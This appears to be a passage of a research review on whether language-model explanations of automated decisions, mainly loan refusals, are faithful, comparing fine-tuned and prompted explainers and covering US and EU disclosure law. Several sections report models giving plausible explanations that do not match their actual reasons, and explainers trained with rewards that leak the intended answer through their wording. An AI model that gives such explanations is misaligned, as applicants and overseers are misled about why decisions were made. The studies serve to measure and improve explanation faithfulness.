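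This figure probably makes the explanations look less faithful than they were. If five symptoms all point to the same disease, a good doctor will make the same diagnosis from any four of them, although all five were real reasons. Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% compared with 39.8%). They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them, but the correct answers may instead have had more evidence behind them.

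### Whether convincing explanations tend to be faithful

Plausibility could still be useful evidence if more plausible explanations were usually more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) found some support for this using activation patching, a way to locate the parts of a network that affect its output.

The researchers first ran a model on a question and stored its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then changed a few words so that the correct answer changed. When they ran the model on the new version, they put back one stored activation at a time and measured how far the original output recovered. This gave a map of which words and layers mattered for the answer. They made a second map for the explanation and scored faithfulness by how similar the two maps were.

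GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the same explanations on six criteria, such as clarity and completeness. Among six versions of Google's Gemma 2, those with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores. The researchers urge caution because they used only 100 questions for each task.

The comparison was also between models. Larger models and instruction-tuned models did better on both measures, but this could happen even if any one model's most convincing explanations were no more faithful than its others. The result might help a lender choose a model, but it wouldn't help an applicant decide whether to believe a particular letter. Similar maps also don't prove that an explanation gives the right cause, since a letter could depend heavily on the debt figure and still give income as the reason.

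### What ordinary fine-tuning does to faithfulness

Most developers fine-tune a model to give correct answers or follow instructions, without training it to explain its decisions faithfully. The evidence is mixed on how this affects the model's explanations.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) found in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that fine-tuning can make a small model's reasoning less faithful. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions, then had the models reason step by step. Much as Yu and colleagues did, they cut the reasoning short after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps to see whether the answer depended on the remaining steps.

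After training on the commonsense questions or on one of the two medical sets, Llama was generally more likely to keep its answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short. The results were similar when they replaced the later steps with meaningless filler. The two larger models changed little. In one example, the tuned Llama repeated in step after step that the patient had eye pain and blurry vision and that this was serious.

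The result is less surprising given that, except in mathematics, the training examples contained only questions and answers, so the model practised answering without reasoning. A lender that trains a model only on past decisions could expect the same problem. Training on decisions with explanations, as in LEXMA, might have a different effect.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) also trained models on correct answers alone. They used two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, on three text-classification tasks. The models explained each answer by naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing a word to reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

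Faithfulness fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons, including all six on news classification, where it fell by roughly half. For example, the share of faithful explanations that named a word fell from 24.8% to 12.7% for the smaller model. Training the models on explanations derived from their own behaviour usually raised faithfulness, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

Other results favour tuning. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used Matton and colleagues' method to compare Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning. On medical questions, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the model with 70 billion weights and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the one with 8 billion. But the test had only 20 questions, and the 90% intervals overlap heavily. McMillan and colleagues also suspect that part of the gain came from the tuned models following instructions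 more consistently and writing clearer explanations, which are easier to score.

Yeo and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally had higher faithfulness scores than untuned ones too. On one set of commonsense questions, the 9-billion-weight model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with tuning. However, they gave the untuned models three worked examples and the tuned models none, so tuning was not the only difference.

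The choice of measure can reverse the result. For the largest model on the same questions, tuning raised the activation-patching score from 0.34 to 0.37 but lowered a SHAP-based score from 0.40 to 0.15. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, likewise found that improvements on one test of faithfulness do not consistently carry over to others.

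Human feedback may make responses less faithful, an effect that these comparisons miss. Chua and Evans report evidence that using reward models has this effect, which might explain why ordinary chat models mentioned planted cues less often than reasoning models did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that findings about what affects faithfulness may conflict because researchers use different methods and models.

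There is less evidence about models tuned for a particular field. Bolla and colleagues tested two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. Removing a cited concept changed MedGemma's answers 23% of the time and OpenBioLLM's 28%, compared with 13% to 33% for the four general models. But OpenBioLLM gave the same answer only 73% of the time even when nothing had changed, so much of its 28% may be random variation. The researchers did not test either model before its medical training, so the scores cannot show what effect that training had.

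These experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can make explanations less faithful, especially in small models trained only on answers, but they do not show that it usually does. A lender would need to test its own model before and after training, preferably with more than one measure.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a plausible but false reason for refusing credit does not satisfy the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

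The commentary also requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A bank whose model penalised applicants for something odd could not substitute a more sensible reason.

Yet the rule does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can just say "length of residence". For the invented applicant, "debts relative to assets" and "length of credit history" could be enough, but the letter that gives income as the reason would break the rule.

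Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, but only if the lender shows that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A bank that sent out generated letters without checking them would struggle to show that.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a clear but false reason would not meet the standard.

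The court also held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that the agency might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to what simulatability tests measure.

The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment. Article 86 of the AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation that includes the main elements of the decision. A false account of those elements could hardly be meaningful, though neither phrase refers to accuracy. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

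These laws do not solve the applicant's problem, because the applicant cannot tell a false reason from a true one. Someone with access to the decision model has to test whether the reason is true.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She concludes that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models simple enough for people to follow without a separate explanation.

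Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. Anyone can read the rules and see why they gave a particular result. Rudin argues that simple models can often match complex ones on data like this, where each column has a clear meaning.

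In lending, a simple model could be a scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and credit history. The lender can read each factor's contribution directly from the scorecard and doesn't need SHAP to estimate it.

The lender must still decide how to turn points into reasons. Suppose the applicant gets 20 points for income, when the average is 15 and the maximum is 40. That is 5 points above the average but 20 below the maximum, so income could appear in the letter as a reason for refusal if the lender compares scores with the maximum. Regulation B's commentary allows comparisons with average scores, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

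Rudin acknowledges that good interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. They are also harder to build for free text and images than for tables. A lender that already has a more accurate complex model would have to give up some accuracy or first find out whether a simple model could match it.

### Using templates

A lender can also keep its complex model and have a program write the explanation. In TalkToModel, a language model only translates the user's question into a command, such as a request for the most important features. A program runs the command and puts the results into prewritten sentences. The language model can mistranslate the question, but it does not write the answer, so it cannot add a false reason.

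Templates would have prevented some of the errors that Feustel and colleagues found. Their SHAP charts showed positive bars for features that pushed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes used the usual reading instead and reversed a feature's effect. A template would have printed the direction it received, but it would also have printed any error in the SHAP values.

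The main drawback of templates is that people find them less helpful. Laypeople rated their usefulness at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the language model, and even the experts preferred the language model on this measure (4.19 compared with 2.94). For answers that drew on written background knowledge instead of figures, the experts also found the two about equally accurate.

A lender could use a template for the legally required reasons and let a language model answer follow-up questions. But if the model's answers contradicted the reasons in the template, many applicants would probably believe whichever was better written.

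## Does fine-tuning produce better explanations than prompting?

A lender that still wants generated letters has to choose between fine-tuning an explainer and prompting one. Most published comparisons favour the tuned model, but many were designed in ways that could have produced that result even if tuning had not improved the explanations.

### What a fair comparison requires

The fine-tuned and prompted models should explain the same decisions. If each model makes its own decision, raters may reward the decision rather than the explanation, as they probably did with LEXMA.

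For a fair comparison, the tuned and prompted models also need the same attributions and equally careful prompts. *eX-NIDS* (2025), which covers alarms about intrusions into computer networks, reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 made many errors with a basic prompt, such as citing values that were not in the data. Almost any tuned model would compare well with them. But Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that longer instructions can prevent many errors, so a tuned model that does better than a model with a short prompt may have no advantage over one with a long prompt.

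The explanations being compared should be of similar length, because raters can mistake detail for quality. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated a tuned model's reasoning above that of its untuned version in 84% of 50 pairs, but the tuned model's reasoning was also more detailed. *UniDrive* (2026) reports that 25 drivers preferred a trained model's explanations of road risks, which it describes as richer and more detailed. A prompt asking the other models for more detail might have had the same effect.

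Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which text, since they may favour the model they know is new. The order of the texts should also vary, but Bokstaller and colleagues kept it the same when they tested their battery chatbot.

Fine-tuned models should be compared with a prompted model that the lender might realistically use instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) compares tuned models with their untuned versions. Clinicians mostly scored the untuned models' explanations 2 to 3 for correctness and the tuned models' 3 to 4. This shows that training helped those models, but a hospital could also have prompted a better model.

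Finally, the measure must not favour the tuned model. On three measures of similarity to reference texts, the tuned diagnosis models scored 63% to 119% higher on average than the untuned ones. Some of that gain is almost automatic when the training examples resemble the reference texts. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) shows that explanations can score high on similarity and still be inaccurate. Six trained explainers scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 for similarity, but even the best averaged only about 33% on factual precision, the share of an explanation's statements that the evidence supports.

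### Tuned models against stronger prompted ones

The fairest test comes from education. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025) wanted a small model to explain error messages to students learning to program in C. They had GPT-4.1 explain 40,000 real errors from an Australian university, then used the errors and explanations to train three open models with adapters.

For each of 100 new errors, four experienced teachers ranked eight explanations from best to worst. They saw the explanations in random order and didn't know which model had written each one. All the models in the table had the same prompt, which asked for three to five short sentences, so their explanations should have been similar in length.

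| | Average rank, untuned | Average rank, tuned | Correct, untuned | Correct, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.50 | 4.12 | 74% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 4.27 | 67% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.62 | 3.60 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | – | 92% | – |

Training greatly improved the two small models and made almost no difference to the large one. The teachers ranked GPT-4.1's explanation above the tuned Qwen3-4B's about 65% of the time, but the tuned models were trained to imitate GPT-4.1, so they were unlikely to surpass it. Another limitation is that these explanations concern faults in a student's program, which a teacher can find by reading the code, unlike the reasons for a credit score.

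Fine-tuning did better in a medical test. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned clinical guidelines into small programs and ran them on invented patients. This gave them questions with known answers, including some about how a recommendation would change if one fact about the patient changed. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on these questions and compared it with GPT-5.0. Two physicians each compared 20 pairs of anonymous answers in random order, using only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly.

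The physicians preferred the tuned model's reasoning in 77% of the judgements that were not ties. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Preferred tuned model | Preferred GPT-5.0 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the facts of the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Validity | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The tuned model's advantage was clearest for completeness, while half of the judgements on faithfulness were ties. This pattern could be explained by the tuned model writing more. The tuned model also included 63% of the reasoning steps that clinicians had written for these cases, compared with 51% for GPT-5.0, but writing more would raise that percentage too.

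Using only correct diagnoses made the comparison of explanations fairer, but it left out the tuned model's main weakness, its lower accuracy. On the full set of cases, the tuned model got 41% of the diagnoses right and GPT-5.0 got 55%. A doctor who chose the tuned model for its reasoning would get more wrong diagnoses.

In online shopping, a tuned model did only slightly better than a larger prompted one. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that the Chinese shopping site Taobao uses to recommend products and tell customers why. Human raters passed an explanation if it was relevant, factual, clear and safe. They passed 30.0% of explanations from the untuned Qwen3-14B, 92.7% from a prompted DeepSeek-R1 and 95.8% from the tuned Qwen model. If they rated fewer than about 430 explanations per model, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Taobao also used the same four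 criteria to select the training examples, so the tuned model was trained on explanations that met the criteria used to test it.

These explanations also had a different purpose from a refusal letter. Taobao's example of an acceptable explanation, shown to a customer interested in outdoor travel, is a poetic line about roaming mountains and rivers with a backpack. The line doesn't explain how the recommender chose the backpack.

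*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the explanations were repetitive, generic and unresponsive to the season. When Taobao added timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness to its criteria, the earlier system passed only 36% of the time. A new version, with more varied prompts and further training, reached 41%. Taobao also tested GPT-5 mini as a judge of which explanations were best, and it agreed with human raters only 45% of the time. That is a reason for caution about the 84% win rate in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, which came from a model judge.

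*Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to the lender's problem. A small decision tree predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a passenger survived the Titanic. The explainer received a counterfactual instead of attributions. The counterfactual was a version of the person, changed slightly so that the tree gave the opposite answer. The explainer had to list each change and explain in a paragraph why the prediction changed.

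The researchers trained much smaller models on explanations from a prompted DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights and compared the results with that model's own. They also tried a pipeline in which a tuned model with half a billion weights wrote three drafts and a tuned model with 3 billion weights merged them. The table shows how often every entry in the list was correct.

| | Income | Titanic |
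|---|---|---|
| Prompted 32-billion model | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| Untuned 3-billion model | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Tuned 3-billion model | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Tuned pipeline | 98.0% | 78.0% |

The tuned 3-billion-parameter model beat its teacher on income when both wrote only one draft, so the extra drafts do not explain that result. However, the program checked only the list, which had to be in a set format. A model could fill in the list correctly and then give the wrong reason in the paragraph. In one of the paper's examples, a draft cited the person's age, which had not changed. Fifteen people also rated the explanations, and the pipeline and the teacher both averaged 4.4 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence.

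The four tests met the conditions for a fair comparison to different degrees.

| | Same decisions and information | Similar length | Blind raters, random order | Prompted rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Solano and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Yes | GPT-4.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Yes | GPT-5.0 |
| *RecGPT Technical Report* | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Giorgi and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | DeepSeek, 32 billion weights |

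### Which qualities improve

The evidence is strongest that fine-tuning makes the format of explanations more consistent. In the counterfactual test, the untuned 3-billion-parameter model almost never produced a correct list, in some cases probably because it didn't follow the format. After fine-tuning, it nearly always succeeded on the income data. In the programming test, teachers checked each explanation against eight criteria, such as being clear and not giving away the solution. Fine-tuning raised the share of Qwen3-4B's explanations that met all eight from 11% to 27%, close to GPT-4.1's 32%.

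Tuning can also make decisions more accurate, but the training data has to teach the model how to decide. Across four medical tests, Shen and colleagues used tuning to raise their model's average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.8%, still below GPT-5.0's 65.3%. When they instead trained the same model on the text of medical guidelines, accuracy fell to 48.5%. Putting relevant guidelines in the untuned model's prompt raised its accuracy slightly, from 53.3% to 54.1%. Training a model on lending manuals alone may therefore not improve its lending decisions.

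There is little evidence that tuning gives a model better command of a field's vocabulary than a strong general model has. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, a model judge preferred the tuned model's medical knowledge in 92% of pairs, but the comparison was with the same model before tuning. Explanations for programming students needed to avoid jargon. Teachers considered 82% of the tuned Qwen3-4B's explanations suitable for novices, up from 65% before training, but GPT-4.1 reached 89%.

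The counterfactual test provides the closest evidence on fidelity to the attributions, and it favours tuning. But the researchers gave the prompted model no chance to correct its mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* shows that checking and rewriting can remove most such errors without training. A lender would need to know whether a tuned model still does better than a prompted model whose explanations are checked and rewritten, and none of the four tests includes that comparison.

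Raters usually preferred explanations from tuned small models to those from the untuned versions. When the comparison was with stronger general models, raters preferred the general models in programming and the tuned models in medicine, and were roughly evenly split in the counterfactual test.

### What fine-tuning costs

Developers can now avoid much of the cost of having experts write training examples. For *Rule2Text* (2025), which explains rules found in large databases of facts, researchers built two sets of 500 examples, each split into 400 for training and 100 for checking the results. They used human-annotated examples only for checking, and a language model helped select the rest. They then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on a single graphics card.

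This saves experts' time but leaves the lender dependent on the larger model's accuracy, so a program should check every training letter against the attribution table.

Fine-tuning takes modest computing power. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with adapters for explaining why a classifier labels a file as malware. Adapters cut training time by more than 80% and model size by up to 81%, but full fine-tuning scored highest on most measures.

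Training can also damage abilities the model already had. In one of Shen and colleagues' medical tests, training corrected 133 answers but spoiled 55 that the untuned model had got right. Taobao made general text 52% of the training data for the models that predict which kinds of product a customer will want, to protect their general ability. If a lender trains only on refusal letters, its explainer might become worse at answering applicants' follow-up questions. If the lender uses adapters, it can switch them off for those questions.

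Whether the lender must retrain the explainer after updating its decision model depends on what the explainer has learned. An explainer that has learned only to read attribution tables can usually read the new model's tables too. One that imitates the decision model, like the one Lei and colleagues built, would describe the old model until the lender retrained it. Customers' habits can also change even when the system's design does not. Taobao updates its product-prediction model every two weeks, and this training raised the share of correct predictions from 36.7% to 37.8%.

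In return, the lender gets an explainer that takes fewer resources to run. Compared with the 32-billion-parameter model, the pipeline that Giorgi and colleagues built needed about a third of the memory, roughly half the time and 62% less energy per explanation. A local model also keeps applicants' data in-house and protects the lender from outages, usage limits and unannounced changes at an outside provider. The training examples could come from a local model too. Lee Solano and colleagues suggest the untuned Qwen3-32B for this, since it came close to GPT-4.1.

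### When fine-tuning is worth it

If a lender is allowed to send applicants' data to a strong general model, it should start with a careful prompt and a program that checks each letter against the attribution table. None of these tests shows that fine-tuning would produce more accurate letters.

If the data has to stay in-house, the lender should first try the largest open model its machines can run. The programming test suggests that a model with 32 billion weights may gain nothing from this kind of training. Fine-tuning makes the most sense when a much smaller model fails the check too often but the lender needs one that size, perhaps because it writes a letter for every application. The task should also be narrow and stable, with a fixed format and examples the lender has checked.

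Better general models weaken the argument that fine-tuning produces better explanations. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, apparently the same one that Giorgi and colleagues used both as a teacher and for comparison. Each model wrote 210 explanations of possible security flaws in software. Two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, compared with 58% and 66% of the DeepSeek model's. A tuned model could therefore beat the DeepSeek model and still be far behind GPT-5.4, whose scores leave almost no room for improvement on this measure.

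Better general models also help those who fine-tune, because they can write better training examples. But small untuned models are improving too, and if they reach the level of today's larger ones, they may gain as little from fine-tuning as Qwen3-32B did. A lender could then use a small model without fine-tuning it and still save money and protect applicants' data.

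## Does tailoring help readers decide, or only please them?

Most tests that compare fine-tuned and prompted explainers measure how good an explanation looks to a rater. They do not measure whether it helps a refused loan applicant learn what to change, or helps a loan officer notice a wrong refusal. Tailoring is supposed to help with both, but what a fine-tuned explainer learns about its readers depends on its training data.

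### What each kind of data changes

Training an explainer on documents from the field mostly changes its vocabulary. After training on lending manuals, it may write "leverage" where a general model would write "debts", which suits a loan officer better than an applicant. But manuals do not record why a decision model refused a particular person, so the explainer cannot learn from them which factor to name.

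Training an explainer on reasons written by experts changes which factors it names. In the loan officer example, training on the officers' notes led the explainer to attribute decisions to income.

Training on ratings mostly changes an explanation's tone and length, since raters can judge those from the text alone. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* trained LEXMA's tone adapter in a similar way, using automatic scores for readability and politeness.

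Training an explainer on records of readers' decisions can change how well its explanations help people judge. Each record contains a case, an explanation and the reader's decision, and someone must also know which decision was right. With enough records, the explainer could learn that officers catch more mistakes when they are told which figure to check, even if they rate a smooth summary higher.

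### One refusal, three readers

The invented applicant scored 0.30, and the lender requires 0.50. A letter to the applicant might read:

> We refused your application mainly because your debts are high compared with what you own. Your short credit history also counted against you. Your income counted slightly in your favour. If you had already paid off most of your debts and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan.

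The loan officer who has to sign the refusal needs to know where a mistake could be:

> The model recommends refusal (score 0.30, pass mark 0.50). The debt ratio lowered the score most (−0.25), followed by the short credit history (−0.10). Income raised it slightly (+0.05). The debts and assets are worth checking against the applicant's statements before you sign, because an error in these figures could reverse the decision. With most of the debts removed, the score rises to 0.55.

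An auditor needs enough detail to test the reasons:

> The model scored the application 0.30, below the pass mark of 0.50. From a base of 0.60, the SHAP values were −0.25 for debt ratio, −0.10 for credit history and +0.05 for income. The letter to the applicant gave debts and credit history, in that order, as the reasons for refusal. We ran the model again on two changed versions of the application. The score was 0.55 with most of the debts paid off and 0.35 with double the income.

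The factors, their order and their directions are the same in all three versions, so one program can check all three against one attribution table. The scores for the changed applications matter most to the auditor, and they have to come from the decision model because any scores from the explainer would be guesses. Pratama and Tseng point out that a supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason actually led to the decision. Here, rerunning the decision model supports the letter, since doubling the income would not have been enough for an approval.

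A lender could try prompting a model for these versions, but models do not always write for the audience they are given. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. People who read a question and its answer without being told the intended audience identified it about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. They thought most of the answers were for high-school readers. The figure was 79% for a smaller set of answers that the researchers had picked by hand from websites. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do much better, but a lender should still check that its three versions differ in more than length.

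### Fitting explanations to expertise or preference

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people perform better when an assistant's answers suit their expertise. The researchers used prompts rather than fine-tuning to adapt an assistant for business software, so that novices got simple, step-by-step answers and experts got short, technical ones. Thirteen users each took two timed tests, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version. The table shows their average scores on questions where they used the assistant.

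| | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5 people) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Everyone | 58.1% | 62.0% |

Each test had only eight questions, so each difference between the two assistants amounts to a few answers per group. The participants' comments may be more useful than the scores. Non-experts did not always benefit from the longer answers under time pressure, even if they would have preferred them with more time. A loan officer might likewise want one line per file on a busy afternoon and a full page when an applicant appeals, so a single setting for "expert" would not be enough.

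Giving people the explanations they like can also make their decisions worse. In Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city, with advice at each junction. About 30% of the advice was wrong, and its explanation then contained a giveaway, such as a mention of the weather. The explanation could be a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. The researchers compared several ways of choosing among these formats, including one that balanced preference and performance:

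$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

Here *d_P* gives the probability of showing each format based on which formats the person has liked, and *d_T* gives it based on how well the person has done with each one. The weight λ is high when the system predicts that the person will choose the right direction, and low when it predicts a mistake.

People accepted more wrong advice when the system followed only their preferences than when it used the balanced method. They gave the preference-only version better feedback during the drive, but seemed to think less of it afterwards.

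Sixty people took part, mostly students, and each tried only two of the five methods, so few people contributed to each comparison. The researchers also detected no advantage for the balanced method over showing everybody sentences, the format an earlier study with 30 people had found best overall. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and the system only chose the format. A lender could reasonably look for one format that works for most officers before building a system that adapts to each of them.

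### Good explanations and no better decisions

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether explanations that had scored well for quality helped readers with five tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained 60 weekly electricity forecasts for the French household in the researchers' earlier study. The same two models also served as the readers. They always had the forecast and the data behind it, and usually the SHAP values too. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without a written explanation, collecting 2,730 judgements.

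| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

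The placebo was an explanation of a different week. In the solved-examples task, the explanations accompanied only the examples.

The small differences in the first four rows are not statistically significant. But the experiment could have missed a real benefit, especially in predicting the effect of a changed input, the task closest to what an applicant needs. On that task, the results are compatible with anything from slight harm to a substantial gain.

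Estimating the size of the error was also an odd test of an explanation, because an account of how a model reached its forecast does not show what the household later used. A reader who always answered "between 5% and 15%" would have been right for 29 of the 60 weeks (48.3%), a higher score than any in the first two rows.

The placebo, an explanation about another week, tested whether an explanation raises confidence regardless of its content. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. The right explanation and the placebo did not differ significantly, but both effects were small, and the placebo's increase over no explanation narrowly missed significance.

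The result for unreliable forecasts is the most worrying. The researchers altered the household's past consumption data to make it wrong for the season, ran the forecasting model on it and had the language models explain the results. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the SHAP values as if nothing was wrong, which made strange inputs look reasonable. In lending, somebody might type an extra zero into an applicant's debts. A faithful explainer would then correctly write that high debts caused the refusal, and an officer might be less likely to notice the error. Showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation might prevent this.

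All of this evidence comes from language models reading explanations written by prompted language models. Nobody fine-tuned an explainer, and no person read the explanations. A language model can read a table of SHAP values directly, so a paragraph that repeats the table adds little. Many people cannot, and Martens and colleagues found that stories helped people understand a credit model. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more than it misled the models, but they did not test this.

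An experiment with people found a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style significantly changed people's accuracy, but those who read explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

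### Training on what readers decide

Prompted explainers haven't been trained to help readers decide, so there is no particular reason to expect that they will. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer to do this with a method called HD-RL.

Their readers decided whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The human posts came from Reddit, from before ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 wrote the others from summaries of the human posts. Under each post, readers saw a list of hints about what to look for, such as informal phrases. The hints never included a verdict, because the researchers wanted readers to examine the post instead of deferring to the model.

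First, three general models wrote hints for 2,712 posts, and 2,452 volunteers used the hints to make 21,263 decisions. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The researchers then trained a model of the readers to predict how likely a reader is to answer "AI", given a post and a set of hints. On posts it had not trained on, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Readers often disagree about the same post and hints, so the researchers put the highest achievable figure at about 73%. A version given only the posts was correct 60.8% of the time, which shows that the hints helped considerably in predicting what readers would decide.

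Finally, they used the model of the readers to train an explainer, starting from Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. The explainer wrote eight sets of hints for each post, and GRPO reinforced those with above-average rewards. The reward was

$$r = \max\{1 + \ln q,\; -5\}$$

where *q* is the predicted probability that a reader with these hints will answer correctly. Hints that give readers an 80% chance earn 0.78, hints that leave them guessing earn 0.31, and hints that cut their chance to 10% earn −1.30. The logarithm makes misleading hints especially costly, and the floor of −5 stops a few extreme predictions from dominating the training. Small penalties also discouraged long hints and large departures from the original model.

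In a randomised test, 693 people judged 678 other posts with hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6. The table shows their accuracy, adjusted for post difficulty and differences between participants.

| How the explainer was trained | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| HD-RL with simulated decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Rewards for its own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
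| Preferences between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The comparison with simulated decisions is the most informative, because only the source of the decisions differs. A language model simulating the readers was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers, so its decisions could not show which hints people needed. Using real decisions instead improved results by more than eight percentage points. This difference is also a reason for caution about *Quality Without Usefulness*, which used language models in place of human readers.

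The 51.0% for preference training is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preferences came from Qwen 3.6, not people. Even for posts written by an AI, Qwen 3.6 chose hints about human-sounding features 83.6% of the time. Training on human readers' preferences might have worked better or worse.

The group sizes are also odd. HD-RL had 230 participants, and the version rewarded for its own verdicts had 119, a difference that equal random assignment would almost never produce. The imbalance is harmless if the researchers chose to assign more people to HD-RL, but if people dropped out of some groups more than others, those who stayed may not be comparable across groups.

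### What readers would do with only the verdict

HD-RL's hints never state whether an AI wrote the post, but their wording can reveal it. For an AI-written post about a student's project, the hints listed "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smoothly structured sentences as features to look for. The preference-trained version listed "emotional authenticity and personal vulnerability". Many readers could guess the intended answer from either list without looking at the post.

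Shu and colleagues found signs of this in the volunteers' decisions. On AI-written posts, volunteers were right 65.3% of the time when the hints used words associated with AI, such as "polished", and 37.3% when they used words associated with people, such as "typo". The posts also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But training encourages the explainer to use such words, because it rewards correct answers regardless of how readers reach them.

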